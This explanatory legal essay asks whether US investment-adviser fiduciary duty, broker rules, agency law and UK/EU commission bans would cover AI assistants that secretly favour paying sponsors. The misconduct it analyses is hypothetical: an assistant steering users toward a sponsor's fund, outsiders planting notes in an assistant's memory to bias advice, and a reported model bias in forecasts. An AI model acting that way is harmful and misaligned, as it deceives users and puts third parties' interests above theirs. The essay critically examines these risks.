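In the United States, investment advisers are fiduciaries, which means they must act with care and loyalty in the client's interest, and disclosing a commission doesn't excuse bad advice. Advertising law requires less, and a company that clearly labels its ads has usually complied with it, even if the product is a poor choice for the person who sees the ad. An AI assistant that secretly promoted a sponsor's fund would clearly breach the fiduciary duty if that duty applied to it, but the law is unsettled on whether it does.

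### What a fiduciary must do

The duty comes from the Investment Advisers Act of 1940, although the Act doesn't spell it out. The Supreme Court explained it in *SEC v. Capital Gains Research Bureau* (1963), a case about a firm that mailed a monthly investment report to about 5,000 subscribers. Six times in 1960, the firm bought shares, recommended them as a long-term investment, and sold its own at a profit when the price rose a few days later. It didn't tell subscribers about these trades.

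The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, asked the courts to make the firm disclose them. The lower courts refused because the SEC had not shown that the firm meant to harm its clients or that any client had lost money. The Supreme Court held that the SEC did not have to prove either. It reasoned that Congress wanted to eliminate, or at least expose, every conflict of interest that might incline an adviser, "consciously or unconsciously", to give advice that was not disinterested. This makes the duty fairly easy to apply to software, because no one has to decide whether a model can have intentions.

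The SEC's *Commission Interpretation Regarding Standard of Conduct for Investment Advisers* (2019) divides an adviser's fiduciary duty into a duty of care and a duty of loyalty. The duty of care requires advisers to learn enough about a client's finances, experience and goals to reasonably believe that their advice is in the client's best interest. In a continuing relationship, they must also monitor the client's investments and generally update their information about the client. The duty of loyalty forbids advisers to put their own interests ahead of the client's. They must eliminate a conflict of interest or disclose it fully enough for the client to give informed consent.

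The SEC requires advisers to do more than mention that they have "conflicts", and they can't say they "may" receive a payment when the arrangement already exists. A notice under a chat window that some recommendations may be sponsored would not meet this standard if a sponsor were already paying. The vague notice in Greubel and colleagues' index-fund experiment would probably not meet it either.

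When a conflict is too complex to explain to an ordinary client, the adviser must remove it or reduce it until a clear explanation is possible. A paid preference in a model's weights could easily be such a conflict, since the provider may not know how often it changes the advice.

A client's informed consent doesn't release the adviser from the duty to give advice in the client's best interest, and the client can't waive the fiduciary duty as a whole. The adviser and client can agree on a limited service, such as a single financial plan, but the Act doesn't allow a contract stating that the adviser is not a fiduciary or that the client accepts all conflicts of interest.

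The standard is weakest on consent. Clients can consent just by continuing to use the service after a disclosure, and the adviser doesn't have to check that they understood it. But advisers can't rely on that consent if they know, or should know, that the client didn't understand the conflict. A provider whose own tests showed that users overlooked its notices would therefore have difficulty relying on their consent.

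### The narrower rule for brokers

Brokers carry out customers' trades and often earn commissions. Since 30 June 2020, according to the National Law Review, they have had to follow a separate rule called Regulation Best Interest. When they recommend an investment to an ordinary customer, they must act in the customer's best interest and not put their own first. They must also disclose conflicts of interest and limit the incentives that create them. The rule bans sales contests and bonuses for selling particular securities within a limited period.

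A broker's duty applies when the broker makes a recommendation, while an adviser's duty covers the whole relationship. The adviser's duty therefore makes it easier to challenge a preference that biases many recommendations, each acceptable on its own, although the broker's rule also forbids putting the firm's interest ahead of the customer's.

### Who counts as an adviser

Under the Act, an investment adviser is anyone in the business of advising others, for compensation, about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. Securities include shares, bonds and investment funds. The SEC's interpretation expressly covers robo-advisers, which are automated services that choose and manage investments, so using software doesn't take a company outside the Act. Failing to register doesn't either, because the duty also binds advisers who are exempt from registration.

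An assistant that recommends an index fund for retirement is giving advice about securities, but one that recommends running shoes, a payday loan or an ordinary savings account generally isn't. Much of the commercial steering that researchers have tested would therefore fall outside the Act even if the assistant's provider were an investment adviser.

It is less clear whether the assistant's provider receives compensation for advice. Subscribers pay for the assistant as a whole rather than for investment advice, and free users pay nothing. But SEC staff have long interpreted compensation as any economic benefit, including a commission from someone other than the client. If a fund company paid the provider each time the assistant recommended its fund, that would very probably count. Payment for ordinary advertising is less likely to count because the advertiser pays for a separate ad, whatever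 the assistant advises. Payment for a brokerage ad under an answer about shares comes closer to counting than payment for a shoe ad.

The provider must also be in the business of giving this advice. SEC staff consider whether a company presents itself as an adviser and whether it gives specific investment advice more than occasionally. General-purpose assistants are not usually sold as investment advisers, but with hundreds of millions of users, they almost certainly answer questions about particular investments all the time. A disclaimer may help show that the provider isn't in this business, but it can't remove the duty if the provider's conduct makes it an adviser.

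That argument will become harder for providers to make as they offer more financial services. *Osaic's Shannon Reid warns against sharing bank data with ChatGPT* (Cohen, 2026) reports that the assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Muse are moving into personal finance. Reid, the president of the wealth-management company Osaic, said there was "no way" she would give her bank account information to an "unregulated AI tool". Osaic works with human advisers, who compete with such tools, but her description is accurate in the sense that no regulator has publicly classified these assistants as advisers.

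### Closer to a hotline than a newsletter

A provider could also argue that its assistant is a kind of publication. The Act excludes publishers of any "bona fide" newspaper or financial publication "of general and regular circulation", and the Supreme Court interpreted this exclusion broadly in *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Lowe's firm had lost its registration as an adviser after he was convicted of several offences, including misappropriating a client's money, but he went on publishing investment newsletters, including one that recommended particular shares. The Court allowed him to continue because the newsletters gave everyone the same advice, while the Act was meant to regulate personalised advice.

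An assistant can tailor its answers closely to a user by asking when they plan to retire and how much they have saved, and its memory may already contain this information. Lowe's newsletter also advertised a telephone hotline for subscribers. The trial court barred Lowe from advising them by telephone, by individual letter or in person, and in the Supreme Court Lowe did not challenge the ban on personalised hotline advice. An assistant that recommends a fund after asking about the user's circumstances resembles that hotline much more than the newsletter.

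Secret sponsorship would further weaken the provider's argument. The Court took "bona fide" to mean genuine, and contrasted disinterested commentary with promotional material from a "tout". It noted that nothing suggested Lowe's newsletters were designed to promote securities in which he had an interest. A provider that sold its recommendations could not make the same claim.

The exclusion is more plausible for impersonal answers. If someone asks for a list of cheap funds and gives no personal details, the reply is much like a magazine article. The SEC's 2019 interpretation leaves open how far the Act applies to impersonal advice. A provider would also invoke constitutional free-speech protection, an issue the Court avoided in *Lowe* by deciding the case on the wording of the Act.

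If an assistant gives personalised recommendations of particular funds and the fund companies pay its provider for them, the provider would very probably be an investment adviser. The provider's status is much less certain if a general assistant gives the same advice but the provider earns money only from subscriptions and separate, labelled ads. Apparently no court has decided either case.

### Schwab's robo-adviser

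Schwab Intelligent Portfolios is the best precedent for an automated adviser that served its owner's interests. The brokerage group Charles Schwab advertised this robo-adviser as having no advisory fee and no hidden fees. But it kept between 6% and 29.4% of each client's portfolio in cash, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC hits Schwab robo-adviser with $187 million fine* (2022). Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out, and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients.

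Suppose a client has $10,000 in such a portfolio and 20% of it is in cash. If the cash earns 1% a year and the rest earns 6%, the client makes $500 a year instead of the $600 they would have made with all of it invested. If the bank lends the $2,000 at 4%, it earns $60 more than it pays the client. The client loses as much as they would to a 1% fee, but no fee appears on their statement.

Schwab told its robo-adviser clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined how much cash they held. The SEC found that Schwab had set the amount for business reasons, partly to make up for not charging an advisory fee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Schwab Pays Record $187 Million Fine in Robo-Adviser Case* (2022). Holding some cash can be sensible because it makes a portfolio less risky, but Schwab's own analyses showed that under most market conditions, the cash would make clients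 less money at the same level of risk, according to the SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022).

Three Schwab subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million without admitting or denying the findings. The total included a $135 million penalty and about $52 million in profits and interest. The subsidiaries also had to hire an independent consultant to review their disclosures and marketing.

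The Schwab case closely parallels a sponsored preference in a system prompt or a model's weights. The company built its own interest into the product once, and the product applied it to every client. A client who looked at a single portfolio would have seen an unremarkable amount of cash. The strongest evidence was in Schwab's internal analyses, and SEC examinations contributed to the investigation. A provider that isn't registered as an adviser or broker doesn't face such routine examinations.

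The case is limited as a precedent because it ended in a settlement, so no court ruled on the SEC's arguments. The subsidiaries were already investment advisers, so nobody had to decide whether a service without a fee met the definition of an adviser. The SEC charged them with misleading clients about the cash, not with holding it, so the case doesn't establish that Schwab would have broken the law if it had explained the arrangement clearly.

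### A proposal withdrawn and questions left open

In July 2023 the SEC proposed a rule that went beyond disclosure. It would have required brokers and investment advisers to evaluate conflicts of interest in their use of AI and similar technology, and to eliminate or neutralise any that put the firm's interests ahead of investors'. Vedder Price's *SEC Withdraws Numerous Proposed Rules* (2025) describes the aim as preventing firms from using technology to influence investors' behaviour in ways that benefit the firm and harm the investors. Schwab could not have complied with such a rule just by telling clients about the cash.

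On 12 June 2025, the SEC withdrew its proposed rule, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, along with 13 other proposals. The SEC said in its notice that any future action would require a new proposal. Advisers' existing duties remain in force. The withdrawal had limited effect on general assistants because the rule would have applied only to brokers and advisers, and would not have settled whether the provider of a general assistant is either.

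The SEC still hasn't settled whether financial advisers' duties apply to AI assistants. In February 2026 Brian Daly, who directs its investment management division, listed questions that the industry might raise about AI models. According to Mondaq's *SEC Director Encourages AI Innovation and Industry Dialogue*, one was whether a model would "require registration as an investment adviser". Another, according to the law firm Proskauer, was whether an AI agent's output would be marketing or investment advice. Daly was mainly discussing tools that investment firms might use, not general assistants.

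In a June letter to the SEC, Foster and Sherman (2026) and five other members of Congress asked specifically about AI agents. Some brokerages now let customers connect another company's agent to their trading account, but state in disclaimers that they don't control, supervise, recommend or audit these agents. If an agent picks a bad investment, the broker can therefore argue that it made no recommendation, and the agent's developer can argue that it is neither a broker nor an adviser, so the customer may find that nobody owed them a duty.

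Foster and Sherman warned that training data may contain biased or conflicted information that favours certain investments. They asked the SEC when an agent's developer would have to register, and whether it would have to act in the user's best interest and disclose conflicts. They also urged the SEC to revisit the issues in the withdrawn proposal. They requested answers by 31 July, but it has apparently not published any.

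### Banning the payment

American law mostly lets sellers pay advisers and then regulates the conflict. Britain and the European Union also restrict the payment itself.

| Type of advice | Payments from sellers of investments |
|---|---|
| US investment advisers | Allowed with full disclosure and informed consent, but the advice must still be in the client's best interest |
| US brokers | Allowed with disclosure, but some sales incentives are banned |
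| UK advice on retail investments | Commission banned since the end of 2012 |
| EU independent advice and portfolio management | Firms may not keep payments from others, apart from minor non-monetary benefits |
| Other EU investment advice | Allowed if the payment improves the service, doesn't impair the firm's duty to the client, and is disclosed |

Under the British ban, which remains in force, clients agree a fee with their adviser, and fund companies may not pay the adviser a commission for recommending their products. To enforce it, a regulator doesn't have to show that a commission changed the advice or that a client misunderstood a notice. This is a considerable advantage with AI assistants, because their answers are hard to audit.

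The EU has repeatedly considered a wider ban. Its current rules on investment advice have applied since 2018. In 2023, the European Commission proposed extending the ban to sales made without advice. The European Parliament and the member states' governments resisted, and their provisional agreement of December 2025 relies on stricter tests for payments instead of a general ban. The Netherlands has had a broader ban for more than a decade.

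The main argument for commissions is that many people won't pay for advice up front, so a ban may leave people with small savings without advice. Britain has such a ban, and only about 9% of adults there received regulated financial advice in the year to May 2024, although the ban isn't the only possible reason. An AI assistant can advise someone with small savings at very little cost, which weakens the case for commissions. But someone still has to pay for the assistant, and if advertisers do, the conflict of interest can return.

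A ban on commission also doesn't stop firms from favouring their own products. A bank's adviser may have an incentive to recommend the bank's funds even if no other company pays for the recommendation, and a provider that sells financial products may have the same incentive to make its assistant recommend them. A ban wouldn't prevent outsiders from planting notes in an assistant's memory either.

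Like the American duties, these rules apply only to regulated activities. Neither the British nor the European definition of investment advice requires the client to pay, which removes one of the obstacles in American law. Both definitions cover advice on particular investments, and the European one also requires a personal recommendation. A general assistant could give such advice, but its provider can still dispute that it is in the business of giving it.

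### Companies as information fiduciaries

Financial law covers only a small part of what people ask assistants, so some scholars have proposed a wider duty. In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), the Yale law professor Jack Balkin compares online companies with doctors and lawyers. People give these professionals sensitive information, depend on their expertise, and can't easily check their work. Balkin argues that companies that collect personal data and invite trust likewise owe their users a duty not to use the data against them.

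Balkin's duty is less demanding than a doctor's and would still allow companies to sell advertising, but it would rule out some commercial steering. Balkin and Jonathan Zittrain give the example of a map service that calls a route the best because a restaurant along it paid for the traffic. The fiduciary model also has a constitutional purpose. American law gives the government more room to regulate what professionals tell their clients than what people say in public, so a duty based on trust might survive a free-speech challenge that would defeat a general rule about the content of answers.

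Lina Khan and David Pozen reject the comparison in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019). They note that a company's directors already owe duties to its shareholders, whose interests can conflict with users' interests. A platform that relies on targeted advertising profits from holding users' attention and exploiting their data, whereas a doctor doesn't ordinarily make money by working against patients. Khan and Pozen also worry that a vague duty would make dominant companies look trustworthy and distract lawmakers from stronger measures, such as competition law or limits on the advertising business.

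Balkin replied that directors must obey the law even when this reduces profits, so a legal duty to users would take priority over shareholders' wish for more revenue. Balkin also sees the duty as compatible with stronger competition law. The first reply is convincing because investment firms with shareholders already owe duties to their clients, but it doesn't fully answer the concern that the duty is vague. If the duty permits advertising but forbids betrayal, courts would have to decide case by case how much a sponsor may influence an answer.

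An assistant fits Balkin's comparison better than the social networks that dominated the original debate, because its users ask it for advice and often describe their circumstances. Khan and Pozen's objection is strongest for a free assistant that depends on advertising and weakest for one funded entirely by subscriptions.

### Loyalty for agents that act

More recent work, such as *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, relies on the duty of loyalty in agency law. This duty isn't limited to securities, so it could cover an agent that buys headphones or books a hotel.

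The SEC's interpretation quotes the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, the main summary of American agency law. The *Restatement* forbids agents to use their position to benefit themselves or a third party unless the person they act for consents. Consent is valid only if the agent acts in good faith and discloses all the facts that would reasonably affect the person's judgment. It must also cover a specific act, or a type of transaction that the person could expect. A clause in an assistant's terms of service that let the provider favour any partner would probably be too broad.

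These rules apply only if someone has agreed to act for the user. An assistant that books a hotel at the user's request seems to be acting for them, but one that only answers a question about hotels may not be. A model isn't a legal person, so a court would have to hold the provider responsible, and the provider may have stated in its terms that it doesn't act for the user.

Lawmakers could remove this uncertainty by imposing the duty directly, as the AI AGENT Act would partly do for shopping agents. They would still have to decide how far the duty of loyalty should extend. A narrow duty not to secretly favour sellers who pay would largely avoid the objection in *Governing AI Agents* to making loyalty the only goal.

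### Disloyal advice when every answer is sound

If a provider is accused of secretly favouring a sponsor, showing that each of its assistant's answers was reasonable may be a good defence against a claim that it breached its duty of care, but not against a claim of disloyalty. For example, recommending the sponsor's fund is reasonable advice if several funds suit a client equally well, but the provider could still have been disloyal.

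In *Capital Gains*, the Supreme Court discussed *Ridgely v. Keene*, a New York case from 1909. The publisher of an investment newsletter had secretly accepted payment to persuade his clients to buy a certain stock, and claimed that he honestly believed they would profit. The New York court held that his belief in the advice was "wholly immaterial" and called his conduct "a palpable fraud". The clients were entitled to know about the payment so that they could decide how much weight to give the advice.

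Suppose an assistant can choose among ten equally suitable funds. Without a sponsor, it would recommend each to about 10 in every 100 clients. After a sponsor secretly pays the provider, the assistant recommends the sponsor's fund to 60. Each of those 60 clients gets a suitable fund, so someone who reviewed their cases separately would find nothing wrong. But the payment changed the recommendation for about 50 of them. If the provider is a fiduciary, it has breached its duty to all 100 clients, including those who got another fund, because it hid a payment that might have influenced the advice each of them received.

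The SEC has already acted against a pattern of this kind. Its interpretation cites a 2017 case against Strategic Capital Management and Michael Breton, which ended in a partial settlement. The adviser was disloyal in how it allocated trades. It bought investments through a master account, then assigned profitable trades to its own account and unprofitable ones to clients. A client who lost money on one trade would have had no reason to suspect anything, since some trades always lose money.

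A persistent preference makes such a pattern likely because it affects the same client repeatedly. The adviser's duty covers the whole relationship, so disclosing an arrangement once at the start may not be enough if the arrangement changes or the client could not have understood how it would affect later advice.

To establish the breach, the SEC would have to prove that the payment existed, that it could have influenced the advice, and that the provider didn't properly disclose it. It wouldn't have to identify the 50 extra recommendations or show that anyone lost money. It wouldn't always have to prove intent either, because negligence is enough under one of the Act's two main anti-fraud provisions.

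The duty could cover some preferences that nobody arranged, perhaps including the bias towards Anthropic that Betley and colleagues found in Claude models' forecasts. If Anthropic were a user's investment adviser, it would have a conflict of interest whether or not it had caused the bias, because it could gain from the advice. An accidental preference for an unrelated company would not create that conflict, though an adviser who knew about the preference and did nothing might breach the duty of care.

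A note planted by an outsider raises a question about the adviser's duty of care rather than the duty of loyalty, since the adviser gains nothing from it. Advisers must base their advice on a reasonable understanding of the client, and the SEC generally lets them rely on what the client tells them, even if it turns out to be false. But a planted note doesn't come from the client, so an adviser whose assistant saved such notes without checking their source would have a much weaker excuse for the resulting bad advice.
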